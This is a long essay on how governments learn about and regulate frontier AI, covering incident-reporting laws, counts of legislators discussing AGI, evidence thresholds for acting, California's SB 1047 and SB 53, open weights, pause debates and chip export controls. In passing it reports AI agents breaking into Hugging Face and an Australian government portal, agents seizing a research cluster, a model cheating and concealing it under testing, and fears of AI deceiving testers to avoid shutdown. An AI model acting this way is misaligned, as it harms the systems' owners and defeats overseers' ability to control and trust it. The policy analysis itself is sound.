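Developers send the reports to authorities in California, New York or the European Union, and none of the three laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government that one of its AI agents has broken into that government's computers. California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

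European officials can ask for more. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each request must state its purpose and specify the information wanted, so officials need some idea of what exists before they can ask for it. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask OpenAI about every intrusion by its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, though officials might well have done so afterwards. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using the model involved in the attack.

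These laws still let companies withhold a good deal. Companies can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They need not tell the public which models they are training, although the EU makes them notify the Commission once they know a model will cross its threshold. Near misses mostly fall outside the laws' definitions of incidents. Wiblin wants Congress to ask for the full story of an episode in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, which he says the company still hasn't told. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, so officials may learn some facts they hadn't thought to ask about.

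### Making sense of what companies publish

Officials who have the documents still need to know what the evidence in them supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which even experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score is fair evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in these subjects. It is weaker evidence about science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It is very little evidence of general "graduate-level reasoning", a phrase developers have used to advertise their models. The brief advises officials to ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

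That is good advice against a company that claims too much, but a safety regulator has at least as much reason to worry about a test that misses a dangerous ability. An official is unlikely to catch that even by reading the company's report carefully, so somebody has to run the model.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office produced some 750 reports for committees over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s to shrink government. A team at the Government Accountability Office took over some of its work in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Even so, Congress gets much of its information about AI from company-sponsored briefings. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, points to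 Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but also a financial interest in the rules they would advise on.

Officials in Brussels also hear mostly from companies. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cites a tally by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The tally doesn't show what was said, and industry employs many of the people who know most. Still, officials with this mix of meetings would hear about the risks mostly from people with a stake in the rules.

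### How many members of Congress have discussed the danger

Segerie reports that 40 sitting members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI) by mid-2026. In a later Q&A, he puts the number at 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats).

His growth rate does not fit his own figures. He says the number rose from "a handful" in early 2023 and has doubled roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have become more than the whole of Congress by mid-2026. Growing from five to 40 in some 40 months takes three doublings, or one about every 13 months. The faster rate may apply only to a recent period.

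The count comes from what Segerie calls the AIPN tracker, which is probably produced by the AI Policy Network. The legislative news service Legis1 reports that this group lobbies Congress to prepare for AGI. Such a group is well placed to keep the count and has an interest in showing that it is rising.

The group also helps prompt the remarks it would be counting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, identifies Mark Beall as the group's president of government affairs and describes a roundtable where he spoke. He also testified at a House hearing in June 2025. Representative Jill Tokuda told him there that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether a state's loss of control could produce an AI that acted independently of everyone. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected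 that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its robot army as a form of AGI, and warned that China was trying to dominate the technology, according to the transcript from the US Congress (2025). Tokuda's and Krishnamoorthi's public remarks about AGI are weak evidence of how much either of them knew about it.

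A second count, *What Washington Says About AGI*, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members scored high, about half the 40 in the first count. The search found no substantial quotation for 151 members. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but warned that the scores were noisy. The second count is lower partly because its standard was stricter, and perhaps also because it seems to be some months older. About a third of the high scorers showed no evident worry about losing control of AI and cared mainly about losing a race with China. A government whose legislators take AGI seriously for that reason might well decide to build it faster.

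Neither count measures what members think privately. Nancy Pelosi told an incoming colleague, apparently in 2023, that AI was the most important issue Congress would face, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. A search of public statements would have missed that. Conversely, a commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in politics wrote that some of the politicians who speak best about an issue vote against every bill that would address it. NOTUS, whose reporter collected members' bills as well as their statements, found that opinion on AI largely followed party lines. That pattern is hard to see in a list of 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats who have mentioned AGI.

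The figures are also going out of date. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September, members of both parties were putting forward proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. In January, a new Congress will replace the one these figures describe.

### The dispute over the UN submissions

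Segerie also searched for exact terms in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's open consultation for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. He concluded that almost nobody was talking about existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

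A reader who goes by "cloud" objected that many submissions discussed such risks in different terms. The reader used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every submission for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar concerns. It found them in 108 submissions, or 7%. In one, the African Union warned that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down.

Segerie conceded that searching for "takeover" had been too narrow, but replied that loss of control and existential risk were different. His software had tagged 64 submissions as about AI that pursues its own goals. He had another AI model read those, and it classified about nine as mentioning extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Nine is 0.6% of all submissions, and he kept his figure of under 1%, adding a note about the 7%.

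All three results can be right, because each measures something different. The word search measures vocabulary. It is exact and anyone can repeat it, but it misses a submission that describes a takeover without using the word. Claude's reading measures subject matter, so its result depends on how broadly Claude applied the word "similar". One passage it picked, from South Korea's AI safety institute, says only that past some tipping point it may be too late for regulation to reduce certain risks, and a stricter reader might have left it out. Segerie's recount measures how far a submission goes in describing the outcome.

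However, he re-examined only 64 submissions, so the recount left out at least 44 of the 108 that Claude found. If the same share of those were existential in tone, about six more would bring the total to 15, or almost exactly 1%. His figure is probably about right, though less certain than it looks. Neither he nor his critic reports how often a human reader agreed with the AI.

The submissions are better evidence of what officials hear than of what they know, because most came from organisations that wanted to influence governments. When a submission omits a risk, that is also weak evidence that its drafters were unaware of it. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters knew about the dangers but named no specific risk, because they feared that officials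 who disagreed about the risk would stop reading. Officials who relied on the submission would therefore not have learned of those dangers.

### Whether information changes what policymakers do

These gaps in knowledge matter to policy only if better-informed officials would decide differently. Segerie believes they would. He sees a lack of political will as the real obstacle, and low awareness as its main cause. His own experience is mixed. In meetings with ministers' advisers, Anthropic's Mythos model helped him make the case about cyberattacks, but the advisers did not go beyond that risk, and some asked whether it was just hype. Burnham's change of mind after the AI Security Institute's letter looks more encouraging, but nobody knows what he would have done without the letter. Researchers can avoid this problem by informing a randomly chosen group of policymakers and comparing them with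 the rest.

Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments in Brazil, which together covered 2,150 municipalities, and reported the results in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one, they offered mayors and other local officials the findings of studies on early-childhood programmes and measured how many tickets for a prize draw the officials would give up to see them. The officials were willing to give up tickets, valued larger studies more highly, and moved their beliefs towards the findings.

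The other experiment, in about 1,800 municipalities, measured what mayors did. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way of raising revenue that several studies had shown to work. More than a year later, the researchers asked the municipalities whether they were using such letters. Attending the session had raised the probability by an estimated 10 percentage points, from a base of roughly 30%. The average effect of an invitation was smaller, because many of the invited mayors did not attend.

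This is real evidence that research can change policy, under conditions that suited it unusually well. The letters cost little, a mayor could order them without asking anyone, nobody was lobbying against them, and the studies agreed. Licensing advanced AI would be expensive, and a legislator who became convinced of it would still need a majority. Well-funded companies might oppose it, and no trial has shown that it works. A 10-point effect is therefore optimistic as a forecast for a briefing on licensing. (One consideration points the other way. A mayor has little to lose from late taxes, whereas a legislator who comes to believe that AI could kill a great many people has a strong reason to act.)

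The Brazilian result should apply much better to small administrative changes. Services Australia's security centre already works around the clock, while the inbox that received OpenAI's email was checked once a day. An agency head who learned of the Medicare case could connect the inbox to the centre without new legislation and probably at little cost.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe an experiment on AI policy in which they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Each legislator received, at random, a story about AI, expert information about it, or a plain introduction to the think tank. Some messages stressed ethics and social effects, and others stressed economic competition. The researchers tracked who clicked links and who signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information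 each raised engagement by roughly 30% compared with the plain message. The researchers were surprised that expert information did no better than stories in so technical a field.

The 30% rise in clicks on an unsolicited email was from a low base, and a click says little about how a legislator will vote. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT brought AI to most people's attention. It measured whether legislators would look at material on AI at all, and many more now do. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in the first half of 2026. The finding about stories is less dated. Krishnamoorthi's use of *The Matrix* was probably a good tactic, but if a vivid story draws as much interest as the best evidence, legislators may be as easy to interest in a minor danger as in a grave one.

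Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on loss of control or on rules for advanced AI, although one would be feasible. If researchers briefed a random half of the 535 members of Congress, they could reliably detect a rise from 7% to about 15% in the share who later raised the subject in public. They would probably miss a much smaller effect, and members would talk to one another, which would weaken the comparison. With more than 7,000 state legislators, they could detect smaller effects, and they could track bill sponsorship and recorded votes instead of clicks.

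## How much evidence a government should require before acting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report was written to help policymakers handle this dilemma, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

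Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in the science and to developers' secrecy. Slow institutions and competition between companies make the problem worse, and would do so even with better evidence. Researchers have solid data on harm from AI-generated media and on weaknesses in computer security, but the case for dangers from future systems depends on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how much evidence is enough.

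### The case for a high standard

In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to California's governor to oppose an AI safety bill, SB 1047. They argued there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements and argues against them.

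Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that a probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past cases to check it against. Insurers, by contrast, can price car insurance because there have been many car crashes. If a guess were enough to justify government action, anyone could justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster.

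Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to their existing rules until research shows AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Fraud and hacking were crimes before AI. If a would-be poisoner can learn no more from a chatbot than from a search engine, a new law on chatbots will prevent very little harm.

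Early rules can also go out of date. Several governments based laws on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Developers then found they could improve a model by using more computation when it answers, which training thresholds don't cover. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors put the case more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, which presumably means one that is expensive or hard to undo, but they did not demand proof before every measure. It is hard to disagree that a ban needs more evidence than a reporting requirement, but this principle doesn't specify how much more.

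### The probability at which acting pays

How much evidence a government should require depends on what is at stake. Suppose a policy causes a loss of 2, in whatever unit, whether or not a certain danger is real, and prevents a loss of 50 if it is. Without the policy, the expected loss is 50 times the probability that the danger is real. Acting is better when that exceeds 2, which means the probability exceeds 2/50, or 4%. In general, the threshold is the loss the policy causes divided by the loss it would prevent.

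Suppose the government could learn for certain, before it decides, whether the danger is real. It would pay the 2 only if the danger were real, so its expected cost would be 2 times the probability of danger. The information is worth what it saves compared with the best choice the government could make without it. At a probability of 10%, that choice is to act, which costs 2. With the information, the expected cost is 0.2, so the information is worth 1.8.

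| Probability that the danger is real | Expected loss without the policy | Better choice without more information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | Do not act | 1.44 |
| 4% | 2 | Either | 1.92 |
| 10% | 5 | Act | 1.8 |
| 50% | 25 | Act | 1 |

Information is worth most when the probability that the danger is real is 4%, where acting and not acting have the same expected cost. At 50%, a minister is as unsure as possible whether the danger is real, but the policy is clearly the right choice because it costs 2 and going without it costs 25 on average. Perfect information would save only 1 on average, by sparing the government an unnecessary expense half the time. A minister can therefore be very unsure about a danger and still know what to do. A minister who required 95% certainty before acting would, at 94%, refuse to pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 47.

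The example assumes that the policy would prevent the entire loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 8%. The example also assumes that the policy can't backfire, that everyone agrees on the cost and the loss, and that both can be measured on the same scale, which is difficult when the cost is a company's delay and the loss is human lives. It also treats information as free and immediately available.

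That last assumption matters a great deal, because waiting for evidence usually has a cost. Suppose the evidence takes a year to arrive and, if the danger is real, a tenth of the loss happens during that year. Waiting then costs 7 if the danger is real (5 in harm, and 2 for the policy afterwards) and nothing if it isn't. If the probability of danger is 10%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.7, which is less than the 2 it costs to act now. At 50% the expected cost rises to 3.5, and the government should act now. Acting now becomes the better choice above a probability of about 29%, or about 7% if half the loss would happen during the wait. These figures understate the cost of waiting, because they assume that a year of research is certain to settle the question and that the government then acts immediately.

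Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this calculation depends on a probability nobody knows. That matters little when the stakes are moderate, because the government needs to judge only whether the probability is above or below 4%, and if it does nothing, it has in effect judged that the probability is below. But if the loss is 50,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.004%. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is above or below that, so the calculation no longer helps, and people can always strengthen the case for acting by imagining a larger disaster.

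### Three objections to a high standard

Casper and colleagues consider evidence indispensable, but they object to requiring so much that governments never get it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect dangers without precedent, and that industries have long demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

The bias in the evidence comes partly from what companies choose to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the cause. Bias also arises because researchers study what they can measure. They can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but they have more trouble detecting the subtler associations it still makes. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers.

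Casper and colleagues are clearly right about disclosure. OpenAI told the public less about the Medicare break-in than it told the Australian agency, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Selective disclosure changes what a government should conclude when it hears nothing. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If signs of a real danger would reach the public 95% of the time, and none have, the chance falls to about 0.6%, well below the 4% threshold. If company secrecy means that signs would reach the public only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, and the government should still act.

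But bias can also make AI seem more dangerous than it is. A company may exaggerate its product's dangers to make it seem powerful, and campaigners raise money by finding threats. Some of the evidence of bias is also old. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis that found 100 influential machine-learning papers paid far more attention to performance than to people's rights, but those papers date from 2008 to 2019, before most of today's research on AI safety. Policymakers should correct for each bias they can identify, without assuming danger wherever evidence is missing.

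Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986, as an example of a danger without precedent. Nine safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would survive nine of them about 39% of the time. But there were also warnings before the disaster. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights and advised against the launch. Managers overruled them, discounting these near misses because no shuttle had yet been lost. The case therefore supports counting near misses as evidence, but does little to support acting without any evidence.

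The ozone layer is a better example. In 1974 chemists predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The government acted on a theory with laboratory support, which was enough evidence because spray cans had cheap substitutes and the possible loss was large.

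To show how industries have used the demand for evidence, Casper and colleagues print three anonymous quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer arguing against action on climate change, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The wording is very similar, but the amount of evidence available differed. The tobacco industry was asking for more evidence in 1965 when the case against smoking was already strong. The US Surgeon General had reported the year before that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2024, by contrast, there was little evidence on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

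Casper and colleagues picked cases in which delay was a mistake, and those cases alone cannot show how often governments are right to demand evidence before acting. Governments have also raised false alarms. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that had given rats bladder cancer. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after research showed that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people.

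History gives good reason to ask anyone who wants more evidence what would be enough. Transformer suggested after the SB 1047 veto that people who wouldn't name any trigger for action might just oppose regulation. It favoured "if-then commitments", which settle in advance what protections a developer must have if its model has a certain dangerous ability. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer might have to ensure that even a determined user couldn't get that advice from it. A sceptic who expects no such model gives up little by agreeing. The weakness of these commitments is that somebody has to detect when a model has the dangerous ability, and METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer itself considered it too early to write particular triggers into law.

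### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules supply the missing knowledge.

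They list 15 goals. The first is a public institute that studies the risks and evaluates systems. Nine more would make developers document what they do. Developers would register each frontier system, describe its intended uses and scale, report their own risk assessments, and commission an independent one. They would also document their plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power, and any shutdown procedures. Two more goals would let others scrutinize these documents. Officials would see them in full and the public in redacted form, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting.

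The duty to document matters because companies otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may help their opponents in court. A company can protect itself by never looking for risks if the law requires only incident reports, but not if it must write a risk assessment.

By their count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025. The United States and Britain each fully met one, which was to have an institute. The American score would be higher today because of state laws.

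The worked example helps show why a process rule can be worth having when little is known. A reporting rule prevents none of the loss directly, but it provides information. At a probability of 3%, where the main policy isn't worth adopting, perfect information is still worth 1.44. A reporting rule that cost 0.1 would be worth adopting if it delivered about 7% of that value, which would require officials to read the reports and act on them. But Casper and colleagues are a little too confident that all 15 goals impose little burden. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent assessment can take weeks of experts' time and may delay a release.

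Bommasani and a slightly different group of co-authors had moved close to this position by July 2025. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, track harm after it, and make major companies disclose more about their safety practices. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to hold off regulation. They also declared their links with AI companies, after Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 17 authors in 2024 had not declared theirs.

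The two groups still disagree about testing, which Casper and colleagues would require and Bommasani's group would encourage. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computation or cost, arguing that a badly placed threshold in a reporting law would at worst make some companies file unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such thresholds alone. It also wants stronger defences outside AI, such as better computer security, and legal protection for outside researchers, who can be banned or sued for breaking a model's safeguards to test them.

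The larger disagreement between the two camps is over what counts as evidence. Bommasani's group observes that evidence in health policy usually means trials or observational data, whereas economists also accept theory and forecasts. A danger that has never occurred can therefore meet the economists' standard, if the theory is good, but not the medical one. Few dispute the need to gather more evidence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also calls for developers to report more.

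### Open model weights in the United States

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it privately. This helps researchers and small companies, but it also lets people remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a report on what to do about the most powerful models of this kind. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024.

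NTIA considered three options: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and either leaving the matter alone or promoting openness. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so it chose monitoring. The government would collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crossed a threshold. NTIA argued that a ban on releasing weights would also cut off evidence, since researchers learn about models partly by downloading them.

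It was reasonable to gather more evidence first, but waiting carried a risk that NTIA itself identified. Evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its developer has released it, when a restriction can no longer remove it from circulation. NTIA therefore wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. If open models are a year behind and a law takes two years to pass, the law passes a year too late. NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, so its plan depended on building that capacity first.

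President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has since encouraged open models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The US safety review of AI models does not cover open-weight ones either, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026). There is little sign that officials ever set the thresholds NTIA wanted.

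Chinese companies have become major suppliers of open-weight models. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. American officials had discussed discouraging the use of such models by making companies disclose it, but had stopped short of restrictions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. By November Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, had asked whether a government could implement a ban at all.

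NTIA's 2024 decision kept open the legal option of restricting model weights, but that option is less useful now. This doesn't make the decision a mistake, because an American ban would not have bound Chinese developers, and NTIA had warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not impose similar limits. The government's clearer failure came afterwards, when it did not do the monitoring needed to justify the delay.

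### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to shut those models down.

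Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but said any law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that the companies acknowledged the risks.

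The two halves of Newsom's position are compatible if evidence includes experiments and forecasts, but very hard to reconcile if it means only recorded harm. His other objections were that the bill singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not have answered these objections, because they were about the bill's design.

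Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers for what he called a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and they published their final report in June 2025. They rejected the narrow reading of evidence, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were also among Bommasani's co-authors that July, so the agreement between the two sets of proposals does not independently confirm either.

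Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It mainly imposes disclosure duties, and Wiener had dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. It still uses the amount of training computation to determine which models it covers, the feature Newsom had criticised. That is consistent with Casper and colleagues' view that a crude threshold does little harm in a law about reporting.

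The evidence had grown in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the bill had changed more than the evidence. A less burdensome measure can be justified by a lower probability of danger, so Newsom could have signed SB 53 without being more worried than he was in 2024. Politics probably mattered too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a disclosure law gave the industry less to object to.

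SB 53 is still in force, although Congress may override parts of it. The law's narrow definition of a critical incident limits the evidence it produces. OpenAI, for example, would probably not have had to report the Medicare break-in. A similar rule wouldn't have covered Challenger's damaged seals either. California's legislature could widen the definition to include unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, which would mean little extra work for developers that already investigate them.

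## When a policy could make matters worse

In the last section's worked example, a policy could only help or waste money. Some policies backfire and increase the harm they aim to reduce.

Suppose a country makes developers get a licence before they train the most capable models. If developers ignore the requirement, the policy has failed. If the policy makes models safer but delays new medicines for years, the delay may outweigh the gain in safety. The policy backfires if developers respond by moving to a country with no safety rules and building the same models there with less care. Lock-in is a separate problem, in which a rule is hard to change even after it has proved wrong. It can prolong a backfire, but it can also prolong a rule that is useless or whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

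Often nobody knows in advance whether a policy would do good or harm on balance. This is called sign uncertainty, and it is harder to deal with than doubt about how much good a policy would do. A government can fix a policy that achieves too little by enforcing it more strictly, but enforcing a policy that backfires more strictly does more damage.

### How a rule can increase the danger

When a country restricts training, development can move to less careful places. Developers who dislike the restriction may relocate, or stay and rent computers abroad. Careful companies are more likely to obey, so the work that moves tends to be what most needed supervision. The total danger may still fall. If a tenth of development moved and became three times as dangerous, the restriction would reduce the total as long as it made the other nine tenths more than about 22% safer.

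If a government pauses large training runs while chipmakers keep improving and selling their chips, computing power can build up. Researchers call this a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers use all the extra computing power at once. The abilities of AI models then jump instead of rising in steps, and testers never get to study the models that would have come in between.

A rule can also make rival countries race. If one country pauses alone, another catches up, and with a smaller lead both have less time to spare for safety. Trying to slow a rival down can have a similar effect, because a government that thinks another is trying to cripple its industry has a reason to spend more and take less care over safety.

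Finally, a policy can concentrate power in whoever enforces it. To enforce a ban on training, officials must know who owns the chips, inspect how the owners use them, and be able to stop the training. As training gets cheaper, officials have to watch more people. They also decide who may build a very valuable technology, and they could use that power to favour allies or punish critics.

### Nora Belrose's case against a pause

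In 2023 a group of people who took the dangers of AI seriously debated whether to pause its development. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire. Some of her premises have since held up better than others.

Belrose argued that researchers learn to make AI safe by trying methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would leave them with models no better than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general system to study and, in her view, produced theories that led nowhere. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early theory had anticipated the later direction of research. Events have mostly supported Belrose. METR learned about cheating and concealment by testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could have learned from GPT-4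 how well recent models recognise that they are being tested. But the same evidence could equally support pausing later. Some people wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, lasting no longer than the careful developers' lead over everyone else. However, nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is.

Belrose also thought alignment was going well, because GPT-4 mostly did what people asked and developers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Critics such as Steven Byrnes answered that a model might behave well towards people with power over it while having other goals. Belrose's view looks weaker after 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into an Australian government portal. The attacks don't prove that the agents had hidden goals, but they suggest that a chatbot's good behaviour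 was a poor guide to what agents would do. No one has yet used access to a network's numbers to build a reliable test for hidden goals.

Her next premise was that AI would progress gradually if left alone, whereas a pause would produce a dangerous jump. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, developers could buy 16 times as much. After one year they could buy only about 32% more, although they might also have stockpiled chips. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long pause that leaves chipmaking alone and ends suddenly, but a weak one to a pause that is short or that governments lift in stages. A long pause would also deter some of the customers who pay for better chips, so the doubling might slow. Progress without a pause, meanwhile, looks less gradual than it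 did. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, progress can speed up sharply without any pause.

Belrose expected any pause that governments actually adopted to leave out important countries. Developers would set up illegal labs using foreign computers. The least cautious researchers would go to work for labs based in other countries, perhaps without leaving home, and the governments of those countries would encourage investment in AI to get ahead. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, cited international successes such as the bans on CFCs and human cloning. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons, and Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued. Belrose has been right about the politics so far, since three years later no such agreement exists and Trump rejected global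 regulation at his November talks with Xi.

She feared that if a global pause somehow came about, the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett added that temporary bans can become permanent, as the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests did. Alexander thought fears of a world dictatorship were silly, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. He took the risk of permanence more seriously, noting that California had nearly banned new houses without becoming a police state. A ban can become permanent without making matters worse, though, and few people regret that the one on above-ground nuclear tests lasted.

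The remaining argument is a good one against a long pause by one country that does not cover chips and ends all at once. It is much weaker against a short pause that China and the United States both join, but nobody has shown how to bring one about. Manheim came to think that the two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen rather than about values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

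### Chip export controls on China

Export controls offer better evidence than a hypothetical pause because researchers can study what Chinese firms did. The United States began its current campaign in 2018 by pressing the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in October 2022 it restricted AI chips. It wanted to slow Chinese AI, so the controls would have backfired if China ended up with more capable AI than it would have had without them.

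Export controls have probably reduced China's supply of AI chips a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

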